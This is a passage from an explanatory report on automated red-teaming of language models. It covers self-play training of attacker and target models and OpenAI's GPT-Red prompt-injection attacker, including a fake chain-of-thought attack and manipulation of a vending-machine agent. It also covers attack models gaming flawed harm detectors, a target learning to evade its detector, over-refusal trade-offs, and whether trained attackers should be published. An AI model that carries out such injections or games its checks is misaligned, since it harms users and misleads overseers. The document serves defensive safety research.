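| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

Each repair worked well against the attack model that had supplied the training data. The first round reduced the original attack model's success rate from 54.9% to 16.4%, and later rounds reduced it further, so later training did not undo the earlier gains. But the attack model was also being trained, and the final target gave harmful replies 74.0% of the time against the latest version, compared with only 3.1% against the original. The target's failure rate on the fixed test set was 7%, so that test did not reveal the weakness.

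When the researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller Alibaba model in both roles, the final attack model succeeded only 1.1% of the time against the final target. Diao and colleagues call the two experiments consistent. The target did improve in both, but the attack model fell far behind it in the second experiment after keeping up in the first.

Training in rounds worked better than training the original target on all three rounds of data at once, which reduced its failure rate on the fixed test set only to 26.8%.

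### One model in both roles

In online self-play, both sides learn from each new batch of exchanges, so neither spends a whole round training on old attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a single 8-billion-parameter model for both roles. The model rewrites a given request as an attack, then answers that attack as the target. In each role, it can reason before writing, but the other role never receives this reasoning.

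The target earns reward for a harmless reply, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attack model's reward for each exchange is the exact opposite. Half of the starting requests are harmless, and the attack model earns an extra reward if its rewrite stays in the same category, harmful or harmless, as the original. For the kettle shop, a harmless request might be "My Birchway kettle broke. Which of yours should I buy?" If the assistant refuses because the message mentions Birchway, the attack model wins.

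Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem that no prompt can produce an unsafe reply at Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Suppose that every exchange gets a score from −1 to 1, that unsafe replies score below zero, and that a plain refusal scores exactly zero. The target tries to raise the score and the attack model tries to lower it. If any prompt still led to an unsafe reply at equilibrium, the attack model could write that prompt every time, so the average score would be below zero. But the target could then raise the average to zero by refusing everything, so the two sides would not be at equilibrium.

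The theorem's guarantee is limited because it doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, and "unsafe" means whatever the scoring model marks as unsafe. The proof also assumes an attack model that can write any prompt, whereas the one in the experiment rewrites requests from a list. An assistant that refuses every question would satisfy the theorem too, so the researchers added rewards for answering harmless requests.

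In the experiments, self-play produced attacks that were about a fifth more varied, by an embedding-based measure, than those from an attack model trained against a fixed target. The model trained against the fixed target kept a high success rate, but only about half of its rewrites preserved whether the original request was harmful or harmless, because changing the task was easier than disguising the request.

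The self-play target was also safer than one trained on a fixed collection of attacks. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time against the self-play target and 43.2% against the fixed-attack target. Both targets had additional training on ordinary conversations. However, the self-play target answered only 80.6% of the harmless requests that resemble attacks, compared with 89.4% for the fixed-attack target and 99.2% for the starting model. Its score on an instruction-following test also fell from 73.8% to 59.2%, though training on fixed attacks lowered the score by about the same amount.

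### Two models with different rewards

Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the attack model and the target separate and updated them alternately, ten training steps at a time, using the group-relative method. The target's reward is 1 minus the attack model's reward for the reply when the goal is harmful, and the target is rewarded for relevance and detail when the request is ordinary.

They trained the attack model alone first. When both models started untrained, the target dominated, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. Without this initial training, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the finished target rose from 21.8% to 32.1% on average over three runs. The runs varied so much that the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

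The table compares several ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter target. The second row is Liu and colleagues' single-model method. AdvGame is another method with two separate models. Its developers supplied the figures for the first three rows. The first three columns give attack success rates on public test sets. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the target answered.

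| Training of the target | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% |
| One model in both roles | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% |
| Separate 7-billion-parameter attack model | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| Separate 14-billion-parameter attack model | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% |

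Training with the larger attack model made the target safer on every safety test, which suggests that better attacks make better training data. However, the target also refused 11.2% of the harmless requests in one test, compared with 4.4% after training with the smaller attack model. On a second test of harmless requests, the score fell much less, from 95.6% to 93.6%.

The target improved least on DAN, whose attacks differ in style from those in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may be because their attack model's prompts were repetitive. Training the target alongside the attack model had not prevented mode collapse in their experiment.

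### What GPT-Red may edit

OpenAI applied self-play to agents that use tools, focusing on prompt injections, including those hidden in the web pages, emails and files they read. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI built GPT-Red's practice tasks from the ordinary browsing, coding, email and calendar tasks it uses to train its models.

A real attacker can write a misleading web page but cannot change how the victim's search tool works. The *GPT-Red* paper therefore limits each attack to one tool result or a small set of unprotected files. GPT-Red can usually read the user's latest message and the original version of the text it will change. It cannot edit protected files, such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. The software often also limits the attack's length or requires the attack to keep the original's format.

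Suppose the kettle shop's assistant reads customer reviews before it answers. GPT-Red could rewrite one review to make the assistant recommend Birchway. Rewriting the shop's own instruction to say "recommend Birchway" would be much more effective, but no outside attacker could do that, so a test that allowed it would not measure the assistant's defences.

### One round of self-play

Each round of training has seven steps, shown here with the kettle shop in place of one of OpenAI's tasks:

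1. The software picks a task and one of the target models. A customer wants to know which kettle is easiest to clean.
2. It picks the place for the attack and the goal. GPT-Red may change one review and has to get Birchway recommended. It also receives the customer's question.
3. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the target, then submits a final version. The training process discards the target's replies to the drafts.
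4. Automatic checks, some of them language models, decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid one earns a reward of 0.
5. The software puts the attack into the review, and the assistant continues its work from that point.
6. Separate checks decide whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the assistant finished the customer's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Without the zero reward in step 4, GPT-Red would learn to make forbidden edits, because they are often the easiest way to succeed.

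For attacks hidden in tool results, the two models' rewards are not exact opposites. If every reward were either 0 or 1, a valid attack on the kettle shop could end in three ways.

| What the assistant does | GPT-Red's reward | Assistant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends Birchway | 1 | 0 |
| Stops and gives no answer | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends the shop's easiest kettle to clean | 0 | 1 |

An assistant that stopped work whenever a review looked odd would resist every attack, but it would be useless to customers. The assistant earns no reward for stopping, so it has to learn to ignore the injected text and continue working. When the attack comes directly from the user, the rewards are often symmetrical, and a program can check many of the rules, such as never revealing a secret number.

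When GPT-Red tries to get harmful information, its reward depends on how close the target's reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. OpenAI rejects prompts that already contain the harmful content and only ask the target to translate or reword it, because the reply would give the attacker nothing new.

The drafts in step 3 are a form of search. OpenAI compared refining one attack over many queries with making the same number of independent attempts. Refining worked better, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. GPT-Red also learned to write small programs that test many variations at once.

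### Why many targets worked better than one

In early experiments with only one target, the attack model often ended up using a narrow type of attack. OpenAI had more success with many targets, especially when they were robust to different attacks. If questions about sisters work on one kettle shop assistant and requests for comparisons work on another, an attack model that always mentions a sister fails against the second. It gets more reward by using its test queries to find out which assistant it is attacking.

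OpenAI checked this by training an early version against nine targets that did not learn, then trying the attacks found against each target on the other eight. Many did not transfer, so the attack model had been adapting to individual targets. The same model succeeded against different targets by using different attacks, whereas in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the failure to transfer was a sign that the repetitive attack model had overfitted.

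OpenAI also compared versions of the attack and target models saved at different points in self-play. Later attack models did better than earlier ones against nearly all versions of the target, old and new. Attack models trained against a fixed target became good at beating it, but did worse against unfamiliar targets and were more likely to collapse.

### Query access and the comparison with people

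GPT-Red's best-known result comes from OpenAI's recreation of a public prompt-injection contest. Human red teamers and GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, which were not part of GPT-Red's training. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red*, reports that the attack model succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red teamers in 13%.

Training accounts for only part of this difference. GPT-5.5, with no attacker training and no way to test its drafts on the target, did about as well as the human red teamers. Its success rate rose substantially when OpenAI let it query the target. GPT-Red, which had both the training and the query access, did better still. The fairest measure of the training's effect is therefore the gap between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 with query access, rather than the 71-percentage-point gap between GPT-Red and the human red teamers.

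GPT-Red also tended to make more queries than GPT-5.5, but it still had a higher success rate when both made the same number. GPT-5.1 may have been easier for GPT-Red to attack than a completely unfamiliar model, because GPT-Red was trained against earlier OpenAI models.

Help Net Security's headline, *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), is accurate for this one test. OpenAI cautions in its paper that the result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people in general. The contest supplied the scenarios, and a person might think of a scenario or a whole class of attack that GPT-Red would never produce.

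Two smaller tests were closer to real use. In the first, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulation of it. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. In the second, GPT-Red tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red in the easy scenarios but stalled in the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept making progress.

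### What the training did for GPT-5.6

The finished GPT-Red supplied attacks for training GPT-5.6. Earlier versions had contributed to previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The main results for GPT-5.6 look inconsistent at first.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt injections from GPT-Red | Fails on 0.05% of attempts |
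| GPT-Red in the copied contest, with query access | Fails on under 4% of attempts |
| Original human attacks from the contest | Resists all of them, after correction of one grading error |
| Hard attacks and tasks kept out of training | Resists more than 50%, and up to 89% |

The last row is much worse because OpenAI chose those tests to be difficult. It ran a set of GPT-Red's attacks several times each against a target and ranked them by success rate. It then trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half and tested it on the more successful half. OpenAI also excluded from training one data set from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of coding agents. A resistance rate above 50% on such tests is evidence that GPT-5.6 learned more than a list of known attacks, but some kinds of attack still work often.

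The under-4% figure also needs care because a determined attacker can try hundreds or thousands of times, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out. The article gives the figure as about 3.8%. If every attempt had an independent 3.8% chance, 18 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success, and 100 would give a 98% chance. Real attempts are not independent, since some scenarios may be almost impossible to break and others easy. OpenAI also ran this test without the monitoring and other safeguards that surround its products, so a real attacker would face more obstacles.

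OpenAI also reports that its newer model had one-sixth as many failures on its hardest test of direct prompt injection as its best model from four months earlier, with no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals. These models differ in many ways besides their training on GPT-Red's attacks, so comparing them does not show how much GPT-Red contributed.

A smaller experiment in the paper isolates the effect better. OpenAI trained copies of one target against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts, and an attack model that learned through self-play. The copy trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on held-out tests.

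### Does the loop keep improving itself?

OpenAI describes GPT-Red as the start of a "flywheel" for safety, in which each attack model makes the next target more robust, and that target helps to train a stronger attack model. The first effect has reasonable support. In OpenAI's experiment, self-play attackers produced better targets than fixed attackers did, and Bullwinkel and colleagues got a safer target when they used a larger attack model.

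The second half is less certain, because a very robust target gives an attack model little to learn from. At a success rate of 0.05%, only about one in 250 groups of eight attacks would contain a success. With group-relative training and a yes-or-no reward, the attack model would learn nothing from the other groups. OpenAI has ways around this, such as including weaker targets and giving GPT-Red feedback on its drafts. But the experiment in which Diao and colleagues' attack model fell far behind shows that a loop like this can stall. A stalled loop can also be mistaken for success, because the target's failure rate is close to zero.

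GPT-5.6's results also depend on which model trained last. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but the GPT-Red in these tests had not yet trained against GPT-5.6. In the experiments by Diao and colleagues, targets that had trained against an attack model that had not yet trained against them had failure rates of 14.6% to 24.9%. After the attack model's next rounds of training, the first two of those targets failed more than 90% of the time. GPT-5.6 faced a harder test because GPT-Red can adapt its drafts to a new target without further training. Even so, a version of GPT-Red trained against GPT-5.6 would probably do better than the current one.

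Most of the evidence about GPT-5.6 comes from OpenAI, which built the attack model, the target and most of the tests. Help Net Security and The Decoder reported OpenAI's figures without doing their own tests. The human attacks from the contest are a useful outside check, but people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed, so they could not adapt them to it. GPT-Red has had less practice with images, long conversations and requests for harmful information, so low failure rates against it are weaker evidence in those areas.

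## What a detector's mistakes do to the attack model (2022 to 2026)

An attack model learns to get replies that the detector marks as failures. A false alarm earns as much reward as a real failure, so training makes the detector's mistakes more common. The problem grows as the target improves, because real failures become rare while false alarms continue. Most entries in the hit log can then be wrong, even if the detector judges almost every reply correctly.

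### What the attack model gets rewarded for

Suppose the kettle shop still uses its string match for the word "Birchway", and the attack model can ask three questions.

| Question | Assistant favours Birchway | Detector marks a hit |
|---|---|---|
| "Are Birchway kettles worth the extra money?" | 0% | 100% |
| "My sister prefers Birchway. Is she right?" | 60% | 60% |
| "Who else makes good kettles?" | 70% | 10% |

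The assistant always declines the question about money, but repeats the brand name while declining. When it declines the sister question, it talks only about the shop's own range. It usually answers the question about other makers by praising "the one with the green logo".

An attack model that maximises reward ends up generating a question about money every time. Its attack success rate per reply is 100% according to the detector, but the true rate is 0%, and it no longer generates the question that works best.

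The expected reward for a prompt is

s·d + (1 − s)·f,

where s is how often the target really fails, d is the detector's chance of marking a real failure, and f is its chance of marking a harmless reply. The shop wants prompts with a high s, but a prompt with a high f pays just as well. *Jailbreak* comparisons have the same weakness: *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that if d or f differs between kinds of attack, the detector can change which attack looks best.

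The choice of detector can also change which target looks weakest. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack whose measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based detector, but 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet with a language-model judge.

A low average false-alarm rate gives little protection during reinforcement learning. A detector that wrongly flags only 2% of harmless replies overall may still flag every harmless reply to one kind of question, and the attack model only has to find that kind.

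### How false alarms fill the hit log

Suppose the shop buys a much better detector, which catches 90% of real failures and wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies. The attack model collects 10,000 replies, and the true failure rate is 1%. The detector marks 90 of the 100 real failures and 198 of the 9,900 harmless replies. Only 90 of the 288 entries in the hit log, or 31%, are real failures, although the detector judged almost 98% of all replies correctly.

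The table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger target.

| True failure rate | Real hits | False hits | Share of the hit log that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |

As the target model fails less often, the detector logs fewer real hits but almost as many false ones. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the detector could wrongly mark only about nine in 10,000 harmless replies for half of the log to be right. An attack model fine-tuned on a mostly wrong log would write more of the questions that cause false hits, so the next log could be worse.

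In general, the share of hits that are right is s·d/(s·d + (1 − s)·f), where s, d and f are now averages over all the prompts. *Agentic Security* (2026) derives this formula after describing a red-teaming tool that reported many successful attacks, although most of the replies were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, like the kettle assistant's. The paper estimates that common pattern matches catch about 90% of real failures in modern models but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. At a true failure rate of 1%, about 3% of such a detector's hits would be right.

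Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that if false alarms occur independently at rate f, the chance of at least one in K attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^K. At a rate of 2%, that chance is 18% for ten attempts and 87% for 100. An attacker that keeps trying until the detector flags a success will therefore usually appear to succeed, even against a target that never fails.

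### Why a second check may not help much

The shop could run a second detector on the 288 hits and keep only those that both detectors mark. If the second has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it keeps 81 of the 90 real hits and about four of the 198 false ones. About 95% of the hits left in the log are then real failures. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, about 67% would be. However, requiring both detectors to agree raises the share of real failures missed from 10% to 19%.

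Independence means that a mistake by one detector makes a mistake by the other no more likely. This is a strong assumption for detectors that learned from similar examples or follow similar criteria. Both might wrongly flag a polite refusal that mentions Birchway, for example. If the second detector repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms and is independent on the rest, 78% of the log is right instead of 95%. If it repeats half of them, the share falls to about 45%. If it repeats all of them, the second check makes the log slightly worse, because it removes only real hits.

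*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence about how second checks perform. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models and had people label 6,642 of the replies that one detector scored as harmful. By the paper's counts, people judged only 1,437 of these (22%) harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but the counts fit its finding that higher harm ratings were rarer.

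The researchers then tested four other detectors on a subset in which half of the replies were harmful. On average, the detectors were right only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. They would probably do better on an ordinary mix of replies, because the selection had already removed most of the obvious refusals. But a second check has to work on this kind of selection. If it kept 55% of the real hits and 45% of the false ones, the kettle shop's log would improve only from 31% right to 36%.

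The detectors also tended to misjudge the same replies. One detector's accuracy fell to 17% on replies that the other three had all judged wrongly, whereas it would have stayed near its usual level if the detectors' mistakes were independent. For some kinds of request, the detectors agreed almost unanimously on the wrong judgement, so a majority vote would not have helped. Some of their disagreement with the human labellers may come from different definitions of harm, since the labellers counted a reply as harmful if it showed willingness to help, even if its information was useless.

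One of the attacks tries a request up to 10,000 times and keeps the reply that a detector rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate by the detector's ratings, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

These attacks search for individual prompts and do not train an attack model. One of them uses a detector's scores to guide its search, which is closer to reinforcement learning. People did not find its later results clearly more harmful than its earlier ones, and the detectors' scores did not rise consistently either, so these results are weak evidence that the search had learned to exploit the detector's mistakes.

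### Failures that the detector misses

A person reading the hit log can find and delete false alarms, but missed failures never reach the log, so fine-tuning on hits cannot teach the attack model to look for more failures like them. In the kettle shop, most of the recommendations of "the one with the green logo" are missing from the log.

A detector's mistakes can do more damage in reinforcement learning. When training subtracts the batch's average reward, a failure the detector misses gets the same negative weight as a harmless reply. Training would therefore push the attack model away from the question that caused the failure, even if it exposed the assistant's worst weakness.

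If the assistant is also being trained, it earns reward for any reply that the detector passes. It could learn to recommend Birchway without naming it, and its measured failure rate would fall to zero. Something like this may explain why, in *MART*, human evaluators found a smaller improvement than the scoring model measured.

Using the same detector for training and evaluation hides the detector's mistakes. Perez and colleagues used one classifier to select questions for fine-tuning, provide the reward and calculate the final success rates. The rise they report is therefore in replies that this classifier marked as offensive. The examples they print include real failures, but readers cannot tell from the percentages how many hits were false or what the classifier missed. garak's attack generator also uses one detector for both training and evaluation. Derczynski and colleagues call measurements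 of garak's detectors fragile, because each new model's replies are worded differently and may need their own human labels.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake on 596 replies, each labelled by three people. The table compares the HarmBench classifier with three judges based on small language models.

| Detector | Share of its hits that were right | Share of real failures it found |
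|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% |

Qwen2.5-7B would produce the cleanest hit log, but an attack model trained on it would learn from fewer than a fifth of the real failures. The three judges used the same criteria, and Gao did not tune the wording for any of them, so larger judges or better criteria might miss far fewer failures. The HarmBench classifier may have had an advantage because the replies came from the set built to validate it. *ADVERSA* (2026) suggests that a judge's own safety training may also lead it to miss failures, by conflicting with its task and making its scores too cautious.

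The first column depends heavily on the mix of replies. About 45% of the replies in this test were real failures, far more than most targets produce. The published figures imply that the classifier wrongly marked about 16% of the harmless replies. With the same error rates and a true failure rate of 1%, only about 6% of its hits would be right. The real share would probably be higher in an ordinary scan, which contains more plain refusals, and these are easier to judge. Even so, a team cannot assume that a detector's published precision applies to its own hit log.

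### False wins in a bank's attack training

In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) studied false wins at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They trained an attack model against a financial-services system with guardrails, which check the messages going into a language model and the replies coming out. In early tests, manual checks showed that the reward had overstated the number of successful attacks. Possible causes include a guardrail that was not running and a judge that scored a correct refusal as a failure by the system.

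The researchers set three requirements for a reward.

| Requirement | What it means | How the kettle shop could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | The reward separates stronger attacks from weaker ones | A near miss and a flat refusal both earn 0 |
| Reward validity | The reward reflects what the target really did | A server error counts as a success |
| Goal integrity | The success is for the goal that the attack model received | An insult earns reward when the goal was a recommendation of Birchway |

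The judge was Opus 4.8, a large language model from Anthropic. The researchers found 274 attacks that it had counted as successes even though its own explanation pointed to some other kind of bad behaviour. One researcher read the goal, success criterion and reply for each case and concluded that all 274 attacks had missed their goals.

The researchers also gave these cases to TypeSafe Jev, a model that returns decisions instead of writing text. It rejected 223 of the false wins, or 81.4%, and accepted the other 51. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how many real successes Jev would reject, since a judge that rejected everything would score 100%. Jev was fairly strict, accepting only 66.5% of the successes that Opus had credited in a larger collection of recorded exchanges. Some of the rest may also have been false wins, but the researchers did not have people check them.

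The 274 cases can't show Opus's error rate, because the researchers selected them for looking suspicious. They would be more than a quarter of the successes if Opus had credited 1,000, but only about half a percent if it had credited 50,000. Either figure would leave out false wins with convincing explanations. Estimating the error rate would require a random sample of all the credited successes, preferably read by more than one person.

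### Agreement with the old judge

Running a large judge on every attack is slow, so the researchers also tried to train a small replacement. They trained Laya, a 421-million-parameter model, on 48,538 recorded exchanges that Opus had labelled. On another 6,038 exchanges, Laya's agreement with Opus rose from 52.7% before training to 92.3% afterwards.

The published figures imply that Opus labelled only about 21% of these exchanges as successes, so a model that always answered "no" would have agreed with Opus about 79% of the time. Laya still learned something useful, because after training it found 84.0% of the exchanges Opus labelled as successes. But the test exchanges could come from the same training runs as its training examples, so agreement might be lower on a new run.

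High agreement also doesn't make Laya's verdicts correct. Laya learned from Opus's labels, including any wrong ones, and a perfect copy of Opus would credit all 274 false wins. If Opus were wrong about 10% of exchanges, a judge that was always right would agree with it only 90% of the time and would look worse than Laya. Liu and colleagues also distinguish agreement from correctness, but they don't report how Laya judged the 274 cases, and they didn't test how replacing Opus with another judge during training would affect the attack model.

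### Removing bad rewards before training

Some false wins come from faults in the software that runs the test. The bank's system first scores an empty reply or an unreadable verdict as zero, so it cannot count as a win, and then removes it from training.

Removing it matters because group-relative training compares each reward with the others. Suppose three kettle questions earn 0.4 each, and a fourth gets no reply because the server is down. If the software scores the fourth as 0, the mean falls to 0.3. With the same constant of 0.1, the three ordinary questions get an advantage of about 0.37 each and the fourth gets −1.10. The attack model would learn to avoid a question that the assistant never received. If the software leaves out the fourth, the other three rewards are equal, so training on them changes nothing.

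An attack can also look successful because it broke the rules. Some of the bank's tests check whether a filter notices a particular personal detail, which the attack model must include in its message. If the detail is missing, the filter has nothing to find, so the system gives the message no credit. *GPT-Red* similarly gives an invalid attack a reward of 0.

These checks also make mistakes. The researchers tested several on 800 cases built from messages the attack model wrote. An earlier language-model check accepted 13.5% of the cases that lacked the required detail. The most accurate check accepted 2.5% of those cases and wrongly rejected 3.0% of the valid ones.

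To protect goal integrity, some of the bank's judges assess the reply against the goal the attack model received, and reject a success if they attribute it to an unrelated failure. These judges can still be wrong, so Liu and colleagues want people to check the results as well.

False successes can also affect which goals the attack model practises. The bank's system introduces less specific goals as successes accumulate, so false ones could make it move on too early. The researchers warn that the system may also keep producing a goal that earns undeserved reward.

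### Auditing a sample

*Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which studies protection for AI agents, describes a human audit of a judge's verdicts. The researchers took equal numbers of cases that the judge had marked as successful and unsuccessful attacks, and read the record of what the agent had done. They did not count an attack as successful merely because the agent had read the malicious text.

They separately audited the judge that helped build their data set and the one that scored the final tests. Average agreement was 94% for the first judge and 98% for the second. Every mistake was a false success, so about 12% of the successes they checked were wrong for the first judge and about 4% for the second.

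A fairly small audit can show how clean a hit log is. If the kettle shop's testers read 100 random entries and find that 31 are right, the share of right entries in the whole log is probably between about 22% and 40%, which is precise enough to show that the log needs cleaning before training.

Missed failures are much harder to find this way. In the example with a 1% failure rate, the detector leaves 9,712 replies unmarked, only ten of which are real failures. A random sample of 300 would contain none of the ten about 73% of the time. Even if testers found no failures in the sample, the failure rate among the unmarked replies could still be about 1%. That would mean 97 missed failures, more than the 90 the detector caught. *Defense-as-Skill* gives a similar warning about its own audit, which found no missed failures. The testers would do better to use a more sensitive detector to choose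 which unmarked replies to read.

An audit can also correct the reported attack success rate. Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* both multiply the reported rate by the share of hits that are right. In the kettle shop, multiplying the reported 2.88% by 31.25% gives 0.9%. This removes the false alarms but does not account for missed failures. Dividing 0.9% by 90%, the share of failures that the detector finds, gives the true rate of 1%. Correcting the rate does not remove the false wins from the training data.

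### A separate detector for evaluation

A detector that played no part in training gives a better test of the finished attack model. Padmakumar and colleagues used one for their held-out goals. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) used a separate judge and human evaluation for the same reason. It also proposes combining several reward models, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports mistakes that detectors share, which suggests that this may not help much.

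If the attack model's success rate drops sharply under the new detector, the attack model may have learned to exploit the old detector's mistakes. The new detector could also be missing more real failures, so someone still has to read some of the replies the two detectors disagree on. If the rate stays about the same, the two detectors may just be making the same mistakes.

*ADVERSA* never shows the judges' scores to the attack model, which receives only the target's replies. The attack model therefore cannot adapt to the judges during a test. Withholding the scores cannot work during reinforcement learning, where they are the training signal, but a team can still keep a second set of judges whose scores are never used in training.

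*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that if testing stops at the first hit, the original detector influences which replies a separate detector assesses. Suppose the kettle shop allows 100 attempts, and a false alarm from the original detector ends the test at the fifth. The separate detector correctly rejects that hit, so the attack counts as a failure, even if the thirtieth attempt would have produced a real recommendation. For the final evaluation, the shop should run all 100 attempts and have the separate detector score every reply.

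## Who may build, hold and publish a trained attacker

Anyone can download garak and its attack model, but nobody outside OpenAI can use GPT-Red. Both projects are meant to make language models safer, but either attack model could also help someone cause harm. The case for publishing depends on which part of the work a team releases, how strong the attacks are and how quickly developers can fix the weaknesses they exploit.

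### Five things a team can release

A project of this kind produces a method, some code, a hit log, a trained attack model and often a repaired target.

| Release | What a defender gains | What a malicious user gains |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A way to train an attack model for their own system | The same, if they have the money and skill |
| Code | Testing without writing the software first | Attacks without writing the software first |
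| Hit log | Examples to reproduce and repair | Working prompts, harmful replies and training data |
| Trained attack model | New attacks on their own system | New attacks on other people's systems |
| Repaired target | A more resistant model | A model to search for remaining weaknesses |

A hit log can be almost as sensitive as the attack model. DeepMind's researchers noted in 2022 that prompts often work on more than one model, and that prompts that don't transfer can still serve as training data, which makes it easier to generate attacks on a new target than starting from nothing. Fine-tuning on hits also takes few resources, so a team that publishes its log but withholds its attack model still gives outsiders much of what they need to train a similar one. The logged replies can also be harmful, such as those in DeepMind's results that contained real phone numbers.

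The risk from a repaired target depends on how people access it. A company that offers its model as an online service can limit and monitor queries. If people can download the model, they can search for weaknesses on their own computers for as long as they like, and the developer cannot replace their copies when it finds a better defence.

OpenAI has published GPT-Red's method and some sample attacks, and it offers the repaired target to customers. It has withheld the attack model.

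### The case for publishing

Derczynski and colleagues compare garak with Metasploit, an open-source collection of working attacks on known software flaws. Security professionals use Metasploit to check their own systems for those flaws, and anyone who discovers a new flaw can contribute an attack that demonstrates it. garak accepts new probes in the same way. Before such tools existed, even experienced testers had to find code published with research papers or write their own.

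Skilled testers are also scarce, so a free scanner helps small teams most. The kettle shop could run garak without hiring a specialist or buying a graphics processor. Wider access brings in people who look for different problems. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) list weaknesses that outside researchers found in released models, including some in languages with little training data. They doubt that a company's own safety team can represent all the people who use its products.

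Derczynski and colleagues accept that garak may at first help malicious users. They expect the overall effect to be good because people report the weaknesses they find and because, in computer security, published attacks have encouraged research on defences. The works they cite for this are about conventional software, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. The argument also depends on people reporting the weaknesses they find and on someone being able to fix them.

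### When nobody can patch the flaw quickly

The comparison with Metasploit works best when a flaw has a patch. A programmer corrects the faulty code, owners install the update, and the published attack stops working on their systems. A language model has no faulty line of code to correct, so its developer usually has to retrain it or add a filter. Retraining tends to make an attack less likely to succeed without stopping it completely.

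An early version of GPT-Red found an attack that OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought. The attack imitates the notes a model writes to itself while reasoning, so the target mistakes a planted conclusion for its own. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* announcement reports that these attacks succeeded up to 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1, and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6. Applications that still run on GPT-5.1 do not benefit from this improvement. According to the *GPT-Red* paper, the attack also works reliably on a wide range of models, so telling one developer about it would not protect everyone.

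The weaknesses that the strongest attacks exploit are even harder to repair. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that, of a selection of these attacks, more than 90% worked against GPT-5 and fewer than 23% against GPT-5.6. If a similar share of a published collection still worked on the newest model, attackers could use those attacks immediately, while defenders might have to wait for another round of training.

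A trained attack model can write new prompts after developers have fixed the weaknesses its old ones exploited, whereas an entry in Metasploit attacks a known flaw and becomes useless once everyone has installed the patch.

Some failures are easy to stop without changing the model. The kettle shop rents its model from a provider and cannot retrain it, but it can block any reply that its detector marks as a recommendation of Birchway. If the assistant can place orders, the shop can require staff to approve them. Publishing an attack does less damage when operators can add safeguards like these themselves than when the reply itself is harmful and no filter reliably detects it.

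The Metasploit argument is stronger for garak than for GPT-Red, because publishing garak's small, old attack model gives an attacker little they couldn't find with a short web search.

### Attackers and defenders with the same method

DeepMind's researchers warned at the end of their 2022 paper that outsiders could use their method to attack commercial models automatically and on a large scale. A defender has to prevent every attack, because an attacker needs only one success. Attackers may also look for harms the company never built a detector for, and can reuse prompts that worked on other models.

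The researchers also saw advantages for a company testing its own model. It can send as many queries as its computers allow, while a provider can limit outside users. It can inspect the model's internals and training data, which makes leaks of private text easier to recognise. It knows unpublished details about the model, although the researchers thought keeping them secret might give limited protection because attacks transfer between similar models. Most importantly, the company can find and fix a weakness before release.

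Query limits can slow attackers considerably. If a provider limited each account to 1,000 queries a day, one of Padmakumar and colleagues' training passes, with about 181,000 attacks, would take about six months. An attacker could get around the limit by opening many accounts, or by training against a downloaded model and trying only the best prompts on the real target.

Releasing a finished attack model would save attackers the work of training their own. The company would still have deeper access to the target and a head start, but the head start is useful only if the company repairs the target before the attack model's release.

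### Why OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal

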